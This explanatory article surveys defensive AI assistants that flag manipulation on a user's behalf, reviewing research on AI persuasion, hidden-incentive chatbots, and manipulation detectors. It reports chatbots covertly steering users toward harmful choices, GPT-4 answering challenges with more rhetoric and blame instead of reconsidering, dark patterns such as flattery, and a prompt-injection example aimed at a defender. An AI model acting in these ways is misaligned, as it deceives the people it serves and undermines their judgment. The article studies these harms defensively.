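# Defensive AI assistants that counter persuasion on a user's behalf

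## What a defensive assistant is and why people want one

A defensive AI assistant is a program that works for one person, reads what other people or AI systems write to that person, and intervenes when the influence looks manipulative. Suppose someone with savings to invest asks a broker's chatbot which of three funds to buy. The user wants the highest return, but the broker has instructed the chatbot to sell one particular fund, which earns the broker a high fee and is not the best of the three for the user. Over ten friendly messages, the chatbot argues for that fund without mentioning the instruction. The user's defensive assistant reads the conversation and, partway through, displays a note that the chatbot cannot see. The note points out that the chatbot keeps returning to one fund and has left out its fee, and suggests comparing the fees before deciding. The user can act on the note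 or ignore it.

This scene has three parties. The user is the person who has to decide. The persuader is whoever is trying to change what the user believes or does, which here is a chatbot but could be a human salesman or a stranger in a messaging app. The defender is an AI system that reads the conversation on the user's behalf. A flag is any notice from the defender that a message may be manipulative, and a private advisory is a flag with advice that only the user sees and is free to ignore. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a defender with paid participants in four scenarios, including an investment scene much like this one. The defender cut the persuader's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. It could see the conversation but not the persuader's internal reasoning, and it could only send private advisories, not block or change messages.

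Two kinds of software can act as the defender. One is a classifier, which sorts an input into one of a fixed set of categories. For example, the developers of an email spam filter give the program many messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, then scores each new message. Messages that score above a threshold chosen by the developers go to the spam folder. A manipulation classifier works the same way with different labels. It outputs a category and a score, usually without reasons.

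A language model produces text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model first learns the patterns of language, and a great deal about the world, from very large collections of data. Developers then fine-tune it on examples and rewards to make its answers useful. The broker's chatbot is a language model. The defender can be one too, because a developer can give it the conversation so far, ask whether the last message is manipulative, and get a verdict with an explanation in plain English. Wachowiak and colleagues did roughly this with an off-the-shelf model and a written instruction. A fluent explanation doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

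### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The defender needs some account of what it is looking for. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, offer the definitions that much later work builds on. They use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. That sets it apart from coercion, which works by threats and other incentives nobody can refuse. Under the umbrella they distinguish two forms:

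- Rational persuasion is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
- Manipulation is likely to have the same effect by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that tend to degrade the person's own decision-making.

Deception is a form of manipulation in which the persuader instils a false belief. The broker's chatbot would be deceiving the user if it falsely claimed that its fund had the lowest fee. If it wrote that someone as ambitious as the user would never settle for an average fund, it would be manipulating them by playing on their vanity, even though it might not create a false belief about the fund. Showing the user a table of past returns and fees for all three funds would be rational persuasion.

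Both definitions concern outputs and their likely effects, so neither requires that anyone intended to manipulate. This makes sense for AI systems. As Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a model may steer its users because of incentives it picked up unintentionally in training, without any malicious instruction. They also put more weight on concealment, using "AI manipulation" to mean covert steering toward an objective the user does not know about. Philosophers dispute whether manipulation has to be covert, and El-Sayed and colleagues leave covertness out of their formal definition. The broad reading is more useful for a defender because it covers any influence that works by hiding its aim, misrepresenting facts or exploiting a weakness in judgment. The broker's undisclosed instruction therefore counts as manipulation even when every sentence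 in the chat is true.

The boundary is still hard to draw, partly because of emotion. Many people take "rational" to mean "unemotional", and a defender built on that idea would flag every message that frightens or moves its reader. El-Sayed and colleagues reject the idea because feelings often carry information relevant to a decision. A smoker whose doctor describes lung cancer ought to feel some fear. The useful test is whether the emotion is relevant to the choice or keeps the person from thinking it through, and that depends on context a defender may not have.

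Selection is a harder problem. The broker's chatbot could make only accurate statements about ten-year returns and industry awards and omit the fee, and a fact-checker would find no errors. Slanted emphasis can change behaviour even when nobody planned it. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries framed the review more positively. But no speaker can include everything, so omission alone is not enough to show manipulation.

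El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same pitch. Real messages are often mixed in this way, so a reasonable person could disagree with an assistant's judgment in flagging one.

### Why unaided judgment may not be enough

People have dealt with salesmen for a long time without software at their side. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, gives a reason why the habits they learned may not carry over. The customer of a used-car dealer knows about the profit motive and can walk away. A chatbot's pitch can arrive in the tone of a trusted friend, and because only one person ever sees it, no journalist or watchdog can object to it. (Whether tailoring the pitch to the individual adds much force is a separate question,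 on which the evidence is mixed.)

The best evidence on how well AI systems persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The team ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI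 systems moved it 4.6 points further. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7.

How the AI systems won matters more for a defender than the margin. When the researchers held the systems to the debaters' message length and typing speed, the systems lost their advantage over debaters who had since had extra coaching. The unconstrained systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the constrained version, and across conditions the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely. Accuracy seemed to matter little. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were associated with about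 as much persuasion as accurate ones. A defensive assistant could try to check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, which no person can do.

The experiments measure persuasion in general and not manipulation, because the researchers told the AI systems to persuade by supplying information. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and persuaders whom people already know and trust may do better than the debaters did. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring about people's politics, but less so about a fund purchase, which the user makes while the effect is strongest.

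In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the broker's chatbot. Each of their 233 participants worked through three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases or about emotional troubles such as a quarrel with a friend. Every decision had one sound option and three that were harmful in different ways. Participants rated the options, talked with a version of the language model GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The model tried to help some participants but had a hidden instruction to steer others toward a particular harmful option.

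In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the model had the hidden aim, against 12.8% when it did not. The gap was also large for purchases, though the paper's abstract gives 62.3% against 35.8% and its results section gives 61.4% against 28.3%. A third version of the model, which had the hidden aim and a catalogue of proven psychological tactics, did no better than the version with the aim alone, so a persuader needs no special expertise. About 86% of those who talked with the plain hidden-aim model described it as helpful. When they gave their impressions, only 13.2% in the purchase scenarios and 8.1% in the emotional ones mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Participants may have been more pliable than they would be at home, because their own money and friendships were not at stake, but it is hard to see how people could guard against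 a motive they do not suspect.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports on a study of 244 management consultants who challenged a language model's analyses. Instead of reconsidering, the model responded with more appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, even when its analysis was wrong. People who want a check on a persuader will probably have to find it elsewhere.

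### Remedies that act elsewhere

A defender can work without the persuader's cooperation. The one in the opening scene needs only the text of the conversation from the other side. Other methods try to make the persuader itself less manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues list several, including instructing a model to avoid manipulative text, training it on human feedback and inspecting its internal workings. These are worth pursuing, but only someone who controls the persuader can apply them, and the broker who profits from the hidden instruction has little reason to do so.

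A defensive assistant is also different from a legal ban. A 2023 draft of the European Union's AI Act, quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Selling someone an overpriced fund might not meet that test, and a regulator would usually step in only after the sale.

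Schools and public campaigns can teach people to recognise manipulation in general. Psychologists call teaching people about a particular tactic before they encounter it prebunking, or inoculation. People then have to remember the lesson years later, for example during a friendly conversation about investment funds. A defensive assistant may draw on the same lessons, but it applies them to the message the user is reading.

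### Epistemic autonomy

Besides people's savings, manipulation damages their epistemic autonomy, which is their ability to form beliefs by assessing reasons for themselves. This is different from having true beliefs, since a person can pick up a true belief from a manipulator. Marchal and colleagues observe that nobody has time to master every subject, and that everyone depends on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts. People can rely on others in this way and still exercise autonomy by deciding whom to rely on and for what.

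A defender can serve autonomy in this sense. The note about the missing fee gives the user a reason that the chatbot was withholding and lets the user weigh it. A note that said "This adviser is manipulating you. Buy the second fund" might give excellent advice, but it would leave the user no reason to weigh. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, draws on the philosopher Elgin's account of responsible judgment to argue that a system that hands over a verified conclusion, however accurate, replaces the user's judgment instead of supporting it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes how the damage could spread when a belief adopted from an AI becomes a premise for further beliefs. A user who accepts that this adviser is crooked may come to distrust every fund it mentioned, and then brokers in general, without having examined the first belief.

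*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that people will more readily accept claims from an assistant they see as trustworthy and better informed than themselves. A defensive assistant presents itself as both, so it gains some of the same influence over its user that it is meant to counter.

How much we should worry about an assistant giving verdicts depends partly on the user. Patients accept verdicts from doctors without feeling that they have lost their autonomy, especially when they chose the doctor and can ask for reasons. Someone about to lose their savings may reasonably want the verdict first. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) favours AI systems that ask questions to open up an inquiry, without nudging people toward an answer, so that people form their own judgments. This takes time and patience, which a user in the middle of a sales chat may not have.

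Researchers call the two design approaches boosting and filtering. Boosting leaves users better able to judge on their own, as when an assistant teaches them to ask any adviser about fees. With filtering, the assistant judges for the user by hiding, ranking or rewriting what they see.

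## Where the defender sits and what it is allowed to do

The defender in the fund sale monitors one conversation without being asked, and can only show the user a private note. Developers could change any of these settings. A defender could read every message on the user's phone, wait until the user asks for help, or block a payment. Wider access and greater powers let a defender stop things that a weaker one would miss, but they also make its mistakes more harmful.

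### What it reads and when it speaks

A defender that reads one message at a time costs little to run and learns little about the user's life. It can catch a crude threat or an obvious falsehood, but it would catch almost nothing in the fund sale, because each of the chatbot's messages is friendly and accurate. The manipulation shows only over ten messages, as the chatbot keeps returning to one fund and never mentions the fee, so a defender needs the whole conversation to notice it.

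A defender that can read the whole conversation with a broker still lacks information about the user's circumstances. Suppose the user told their sister last week that they will need the money by June, and the broker's fund charges a penalty for early withdrawal. A defender with access to the whole device could connect these facts. It could also detect that a new acquaintance in a messaging app has started praising the same fund.

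Access on this scale gathers the user's private information in one place, where a thief or the provider may get at it. Each extra source the defender reads also gives attackers another place to try prompt injection, which means putting instructions in the material a language model reads. This can work because the model receives its own instructions and that material as one stretch of text and can confuse them. For example, an attacker could write "treat this sender as safe" in an email to the user, and the defender might comply.

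Designers also have to choose when the defender helps. An assistant that waits for a request interrupts nobody, but it relies on the user to suspect something. In Sabour and colleagues' study, few of the people the model steered mentioned an ulterior motive, so most of them would probably never have asked for help. An always-on defender doesn't rely on the user's suspicion, but it has to read many harmless messages and can raise a false alarm about any of them. One compromise is to read continuously and interrupt only when the user is about to do something hard to undo, such as sending money, though the user may have made up their mind by then.

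### What it may do

The table applies six levels of power to the fund sale.

| Power | What the defender does | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Follows the chat and shows nothing | No interruptions | The user may take silence for approval |
| Advise privately | Shows a note about the missing fee | The user gets a reason and keeps the choice | The user may ignore good advice |
| Annotate | Marks the misleading sentences in the chat itself | The user sees which words are at issue | The marks colour how the user reads everything else |
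| Rewrite | Replaces the pitch with a plain summary that includes the fee | The flattery never reaches the user | The user cannot check the summary against the original |
| Block | Holds back the message or the payment | It protects users who would ignore a warning | A mistake costs the user a good offer or an honest contact |
| Negotiate | Deals with the broker's chatbot and returns with an offer | The user avoids the pitch altogether | The persuader can work on the defender instead |

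The biggest jump in the table comes at rewriting. When the defender only advises or annotates, the user still sees the persuader's words and can decide that the defender is wrong. Rewriting the message removes that check. A rewrite can also mislead unintentionally. The chatbot summaries in UC San Diego's experiment made reviews sound more positive, and a defender that summarises sales pitches could easily make them sound more negative.

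Blocking is easier to justify for some users than for others. A man in the early stages of dementia may want software that stops large transfers, and may have asked for it while he was well. Most adults would resent it. An intermediate option between warning the user and blocking them is to alert someone else, such as a relative. This brings in a person who can exercise judgment, but it also reveals the user's affairs to that person.

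A defender has the most authority when it negotiates for its user. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes automated negotiation on behalf of each party in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). Neutral systems that both sides trust would mediate, and could find a bargain using information that neither side wants to show the other. This could save a great deal of haggling. But the defender would need to know the worst terms its user would accept, which a persuader would like to find out. A defender that can close the deal also has to resist persuasion itself, since nobody else checks the sales pitch before the deal is made.

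Wachowiak and colleagues' warden only gives the user private advice, the most limited visible action a defender can take. That seems a sensible place to start while nobody knows how often these systems are wrong.

### Trusted filters

Writers on AI risk were discussing such systems before ChatGPT existed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* opens with a prediction by Wei Dai, a computer scientist, of systems that would produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion, tailored to any audience. Nobody could then join a discussion without risking their own values. The opening also suggests that most people may already live in such a world, and that without "trusted filters" they may do well to dismiss fancy arguments out of hand. Kokotajlo (2020), who wrote the essay, was less alarmed. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve with them, so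 that collective reasoning would get worse, though not massively.

A year later, Barnes explicitly proposed the filter in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). One of the remedies there is to build systems that can tell manipulative content from usefully informative content on a large scale, and have individuals use them to filter what they read.

Barnes also describes an assistant that people come to trust too much. It gives correct and relevant answers to everyday questions, and users can see that it is right. They then start to rely on it for questions they cannot check, let it summarise the news for them, and end up unable to leave the product. Barnes put the chance that such an assistant would be technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans at 30%, but called these numbers "very made-up". Being right about train times is no evidence that an assistant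 is right about politics, but most of us extend trust roughly this way. A filter that works well on obvious scams would gain the same unearned trust on harder cases.

### Forethought's guardian angels

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a self-described rough research note, gives the most detailed description of an always-on assistant. Its "guardian angel" runs on top of the user's email, chat, documents and phone. It takes in recent messages and keystrokes, who the user is writing to, earlier commitments and time pressure from the calendar, and keeps this data on the device where possible. Some classifiers then check for common kinds of mistake, such as financial, legal or interpersonal ones, while others check for signs that the user is too tired, rushed or upset to decide well.

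Depending on how serious the problem looks, the angel might do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a gentle question, give an explicit warning with its analysis, or alert a trusted outsider if the user has opted in. It also offers alternatives, such as waiting or getting a second opinion. The aim is for the user to make a decision they will endorse later.

The guardian angel mainly examines what the user is about to do, whereas a warden examines what the persuader writes. In the fund sale, it might stay quiet during the pitch and speak up when the user tries to transfer half their savings late at night. This would work even if the persuader's messages showed no sign of manipulation, and it would also catch mistakes the user made without anyone's influence. But it would miss manipulation that leads to no visible act, such as a slow change in what someone believes about a relative.

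Forethought covers some of that gap with a separate tool, rhetoric highlighting, which flags sentences that are persuasive but misleading or that misrepresent a work they cite. Misrepresentation is much easier to check, because the software can compare the sentence with the cited work. Whether a sentence is misleading depends on what the reader already knows, and a highlighter that works on public text is not tailored to any particular reader.

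Forethought also warns of "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. The worry is serious because a fallen angel could use almost all the same technology. Software that detects when a user is tired and hurried, so that it can suggest waiting until morning, could use the same information to time an offer.

A user's later endorsement of a choice is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because someone whom an assistant has steered may be happy with the result a month later, especially if the assistant also shaped what they heard in the meantime. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study mostly found the model helpful even while it was steering them. Endorsement would mean more if the user first saw the options the assistant had steered them away from.

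Forethought sees nothing obviously infeasible in the guardian angel, but expects building one to be a major software project. Users would switch it off unless it were highly reliable. Forethought suggests starting with something modest, such as a plug-in that catches angry emails or a tool that helps finance firms avoid expensive mistaken trades. It also recognises that people may find a guardian angel paternalistic, and suggests presenting it as a way to catch silly mistakes. That might help sell it, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about who decides what counts as a mistake.

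### Why the checking happens outside the chat

Asking a chatbot to check its own work is free and needs no second system, but it can prompt more rhetoric, as it did in the study of management consultants. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports that the researchers followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. (Stackpole's figure of 244 may count the whole group, of whom 72 tried to validate the model's answers.) The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

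When consultants asked for justification, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support its original recommendation. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but did not change its conclusion. As the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. It sometimes apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model gave users large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested, which could overwhelm them into overriding their own expert judgment.

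GPT-4 had no hidden sales target. Part of the explanation may be that a language model produces each reply from the conversation so far, which already contains its own recommendation and the case for it. A request to justify the recommendation is then, on its face, a request for more arguments in its favour. With the broker's chatbot, the user would also be asking for candour from a system instructed to sell.

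The study is limited evidence about current systems because GPT-4 came out in 2023, and newer models may give way more readily, or too readily. More statistics are also a reasonable response to a request for more support, so the escalation counts against GPT-4 only where its recommendation was wrong. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, and firms to run separate "judge agents" that criticise other systems' outputs. They saw checking inside the chat fail, but did not test the judge agents.

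A separate model at least starts without the persuader's instructions or a recommendation of its own to defend. It can still fail in the same ways if the two models share a lineage.

### A second answer to the same question

Chandler, in *TruthBot*, built and tested a defender that is a separate model from the chatbot. When the user asks the chatbot a question, the software also sends it to this second model, TruthBot. Its instructions are to give the strongest evidence from all perspectives, say where experts agree, and mention important facts that people might overlook. The user sees both answers. A third model, the "Manipulation Guesser", compares the two transcripts and judges whether the chatbot was manipulative.

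This design is attractive because it can help before anyone has proved manipulation. If the broker's chatbot recommends its fund and TruthBot lists the fees of all three funds, the user can see what was missing without deciding whether the omission was deliberate. The design is especially suited to countering the selective use of true facts.

Chandler ran 18,000 conversations on 15 propositions, such as whether fluoride in drinking water is safe at recommended levels. Language models played the users. Each simulated user started at 50 on a belief scale from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for three turns and reported a new score. In half the conversations, the chatbot had instructions to argue for the side with the weaker evidence. Without TruthBot, these conversations moved the simulated users 19 to 27 points in the wrong direction on average. TruthBot reduced this shift by 30% to 71% in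 five of the six model combinations tested. In the sixth, the simulated users moved 7 points in the right direction. When the chatbot was honest, it moved them in the right direction about as far with TruthBot as without it, or slightly further.

The Guesser caught between 94% and 99% of the manipulative conversations. Half of the conversations were honest, so Chandler's figures imply that it also wrongly accused about 8% of honest chatbots in the best combination and about 78% in the worst. Hermes-70B was the judge in both. Chandler attributes the poor result to an overly aggressive judge, but Hermes was comparing two answers from one model in the best case and answers from two different models in the worst. It may have mistaken ordinary differences in style and emphasis for manipulation. That can't fully explain the result, because another judge, Qwen3-32B, wrongly accused only about 20%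 when it compared the same two models. A defender on the open market will usually compare different models, so the harder case is more realistic.

Results also varied by topic. In one combination, TruthBot turned a 29-point loss on fluoride into a 20-point gain, but it made almost no difference to the effect of manipulation about 5G masts (34 points before, 33 after) or economic sanctions (35 points both times). The sanctions figure is hard to interpret because Chandler counted doubting that sanctions work as the correct position, and even the honest chatbot moved the simulated users 24 points away from it. If honest models argue for the position scored as wrong, TruthBot is unlikely to move users away from it.

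Chandler calls TruthBot "guaranteed-truthful" in the abstract, but the guarantee is only an instruction in a prompt, and Chandler later concedes that the model may have biases from its training. A larger limitation is that the users were simulated. A simulated user reads both answers in full every time, while a real user may skim the second or prefer whichever chatbot they have used longer.

### A copy of the user

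TruthBot has no information about the person it protects, whereas *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2026) proposes a language model that learns to imitate one user, including that user's values, preferences and personality. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, has founded a start-up to pursue the idea. He mainly wants these models to help people get much more done, but they would also screen all incoming messages for sophisticated scams and propaganda.

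The argument starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem. Someone who acts for another person (the principal) usually has interests of their own, as when an estate agent prefers a quick sale to a high price. Gwern thinks commercial chatbots have this problem badly because they serve the companies that own them. He proposes making the agent as much like the principal as possible.

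Developers would take a general model and train it further on the user's emails, chats and notes. Commercial chatbots' weights stay fixed between releases, but this model would keep updating its weights as new text arrived, a technique called dynamic evaluation. The system would also keep several versions of the model. When they disagreed about what the user would want, it would ask the user and train on the answer. Gwern argues that if the model captures what the user cares about, "you can trust it as much as you trust yourself".

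Gwern also speculates that a copy of the user would resist prompt injection better than an ordinary chatbot does. A general assistant serves everyone, and an instruction to email passwords to a stranger might be legitimate for somebody. It makes no sense for this user, so the copy would treat it as we treat a phishing email. This is plausible for crude attacks, but a cleverer attacker would write something that fitted the user's character, such as a reminder of a promise to an old friend.

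The deeper difficulty is that a good adviser needs sound judgment as well as the right aims, and the argument for a copy only addresses aims. In Gwern's opening story, he tried to phone his great-aunt, but her voicemail was always full. She kept it full on purpose because she no longer trusted herself with phone scams, and she screened everything through her daughter. She wanted help from someone who loved her and was harder to fool, rather than from a copy of herself. Gwern doubts that he will be able to handle every scam himself in a few years.

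A defender trained as a faithful copy of the user would tend to inherit the user's weak points, because its training rewards accurate prediction of what the user would do. If a user has twice bought something from a salesman who praised their ambition, the best prediction may be that they will do so again. A copy that resisted the flattery would predict this user less accurately. A faithful copy would therefore tend to fall for the same pitch as the user, when the user most needs a second opinion.

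Gwern would presumably reply that the copy should match the user's outputs "but with higher quality". It never tires, can think for longer, and can ask when it is unsure, so it can correct lapses. For example, it could always check fees for someone who forgets to when in a hurry. But it would not correct weaknesses that the user fails to recognise, such as vanity or loyalty to a dishonest friend. To correct those, the developer would have to bring in an outside standard, and Gwern's principle of "mental sovereignty" forbids guiding users in any way that does not derive from them. Users can authorise the correction themselves ("stop me when someone flatters me"), but only for the faults they know about.

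Continual learning also lets a persuader retrain the defender. Once the broker's chatbot has won the user over, the user starts writing enthusiastic messages about the fund, and the copy trains on them. Gwern's design includes a way to counter this, since it keeps a permanent log of everything the user has written and can retrain the copy from it at any time. An older version of the copy, or the log itself, could show the user that in March they had ruled out any fund charging more than 1%. This record of what the user wanted before the persuader arrived may be the most valuable thing a copy could offer. A separate model that does not share the user's weaknesses could judge the pitch.

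For now the proposal is expensive and untested. Gwern advises designers to plan for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month, and estimates that dynamic evaluation at least triples the cost of running a model. In the summer of 2026 he was exploring a first prototype, to be trained on about a gigabyte of his own writing. He suggests judging such copies by how well they predict what the user writes and how often the user endorses their work. A copy that scores well on both measures could still fall for the same scams as the user.

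## How software detects manipulation in text and dialogue

Most defensive assistants need a way to tell manipulative messages from honest ones. Developers usually build one by choosing a list of tactics, having people label examples, training a classifier on the labels or writing instructions for a language model, and testing the result on new text. Weaknesses in each step carry over to the next. A detector will probably miss a tactic that is not on its list, and nobody can show that it is more reliable than the labels used to test it.

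### Choosing a list of tactics

The lists of manipulation techniques in use differ mainly in whose manipulation they cover. Teams in SemEval, a series of language-processing contests, have looked for propaganda techniques in news articles and, in 2024, for persuasion techniques in memes. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers psychological abuse in conversations between two people. It lists 11 techniques, such as intimidation, shaming and playing the victim, and five weaknesses that a manipulator may exploit, such as naivety and low self-esteem.

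Other lists cover chatbots. DarkBench tests them for dark patterns, a term designers use for website tricks such as pre-ticked boxes. The chatbot equivalents include flattering the user, favouring one brand and claiming to have human memories. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) mentions that DarkBench's developers found dark patterns in about half of the conversations they tested. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed list, PUPPET.

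| List | Material | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2024 | About 10,000 memes | Persuasion techniques |
| MentalManip | 4,000 film dialogues | 11 techniques and 5 weaknesses they exploit |
| ChatbotManip | 553 conversations written by language models | Manipulation by a chatbot |
| DarkBench | Conversations with 14 language models | Dark patterns such as flattery and brand bias |
| PUPPET | 1,035 people's conversations with a chatbot | 17 tactics and 5 hidden incentives |

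PUPPET sorts its 17 tactics into three families. Some target emotions, through guilt, flattery or fear. Others target attention, through false scarcity or by presenting one option as the default. The rest use social pressure, such as appeals to authority or to what everyone else is doing. The five hidden incentives are goals the persuader may have: making the user dependent on the chatbot, putting productivity before well-being, extracting personal data, selling something, and shaping what the user believes about an issue.

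Separating tactics from incentives is useful because a persuader can change tactics between messages while pursuing the same aim. In the fund sale, the chatbot's aim is commercial throughout. Its most important trick is leaving out the fee, but omission is not one of the 17 tactics, so a detector that checks only for those could catch the flattery and overlook the missing fee.

Researchers have not settled on a common list of manipulation types. *CogManip* (2026) uses 15 strategies in 1,000 scenarios, but it tests how language models manipulate, not how well software detects manipulation. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) sorts manipulative outputs by seven kinds of harm. A detector's score on one of these sets therefore does little to predict its score on another.

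### Labelling examples

Wang and colleagues took their examples from a public collection of 220,579 exchanges in 617 film scripts. Most film dialogue is not manipulative, so they searched for 175 phrases that often occur in manipulation, such as "nobody cares about me", and trained a classifier to find more candidates. To get training data for the classifier, they had GPT-4 Turbo go through the whole collection. They checked 1,378 dialogues it had flagged and found that only 464 were manipulative. Seventeen students then labelled the candidates from the phrase search and the classifier, with three students reading each dialogue.

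This way of collecting examples favours manipulation that is obvious from its wording. A polite adviser who leaves out a fee would be unlikely to use any of the 175 phrases. Film writers also exaggerate, which is one reason other researchers have looked for more natural speech. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses reality television, with several people talking at once. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) uses 5,000 dialogues from web videos, including hesitations and interruptions. Both are probably closer to ordinary speech than film scripts are, though reality television producers favour conflict. Neither covers chatbots that are trying to sell something.

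### Measuring a detector

Suppose a person reads 100 messages from brokers and judges 20 of them manipulative. A detector flags 25 messages, including 15 of those 20. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are manipulative, is 15 out of 25, or 60%, so the other 40% of its flags are false alarms. Its recall, the share of manipulative messages that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%, so it misses 25% of them.

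The person and the detector agree on 85 messages: the 15 that both count as manipulative and the 70 that neither does. Agreement of 85% sounds impressive, but a detector that never flagged anything would agree with this person on 80 messages. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the person labels 20% of messages manipulative and the detector labels 25%. If their labels were independent, they would agree on "manipulative" for 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of messages and on "not manipulative" for 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Chance agreement is therefore 65%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The detector that never flags anything gets 0. Researchers conventionally call agreement substantial when kappa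 is above about 0.6.

Kappa can also measure how well people agree with each other. If two careful readers often disagree about which messages are manipulative, no detector can agree closely with both. The students who labelled the film dialogues reached 0.596 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. In Shen and colleagues' study, two trained annotators named the tactic in 98 chatbot replies and chose the same one only 55% of the time.

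Wang and colleagues tested several models on dialogues where all three students had agreed, which left out the hardest cases. GPT-4 Turbo had a precision of 79% and a recall of 68%. Its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that matched the students', was 66%. About 69% of the dialogues were manipulative, so a program that called every dialogue manipulative would have been more accurate. These figures work out to a kappa of about 0.26. Llama-2-13B, an openly available model from Meta, did better after the researchers trained it on part of the collection, with precision and recall of about 83% and a kappa of about 0.45.

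GPT-4 Turbo also wrongly flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues, and the researchers found that it tended to mistake swearing for manipulation. Naming the technique was even harder. When the model identified someone as playing the victim, it was right about 6% of the time. These models date from 2023, and current ones presumably do better on film scripts. Two projects from 2026 studied detection in conversations with chatbots and got very different results.

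### Two classifiers from 2026

Smith and colleagues wanted a classifier that could infer PUPPET's tactics and incentives from the conversation alone. It was meant for DISARM, a chat interface that marks manipulative passages and explains them to the user. In a pilot, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 chatbot replies and agreed with a kappa of 0.352 to 0.486. A language-model classifier agreed with them at only 0.010 to 0.106. The researchers' disagreement limits how well any classifier could have done, but it can't explain a result this close to zero.

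The researchers dropped the classifier and had DISARM read the persuader's plan instead. They instructed the persuader, also a language model, to choose at most one tactic and one incentive before writing each reply, and DISARM showed these choices to the user. None of the 12 people who tried an early version rejected a label outright. But the method needs a persuader that reveals its plans, and the broker has no reason to supply one. Trials of DISARM therefore measure only the benefit of warnings based on inside information.

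Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a working classifier in their defender, AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when the classifier detects one of five dark patterns. To choose the classifier, they tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 90 chatbot replies each. A script called for a dark pattern in 30 of the 90. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, flagged 28 of the 30 and raised five false alarms, for a precision of 85%, a recall of 93% and an accuracy of 92%. The worst flagged 84 of the 90 replies, including all 30 with a scripted dark pattern, for a precision of 36%.

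The chosen classifier did less well in the experiment itself. Each of the 150 participants used the chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation, and saw 28 replies, ten of them scripted to be manipulative. The classifier disagreed with the script on an average of 5.69 replies per participant, an accuracy of about 80%. The average error counts imply a precision of 66%, a recall of 87% and a kappa of 0.59. Some decline is normal, because the top score among nine models on a small test is usually due in part to chance.

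The researchers note that the script is an imperfect record of which replies contain dark patterns, because GPT-4o wrote the replies live and may not always have followed it. So two of them checked 150 replies without seeing the script. Each found a dark pattern in 88% of the scripted replies and 2% of the neutral ones. The classifier flagged about a quarter of the neutral replies, so most of those flags were probably false alarms.

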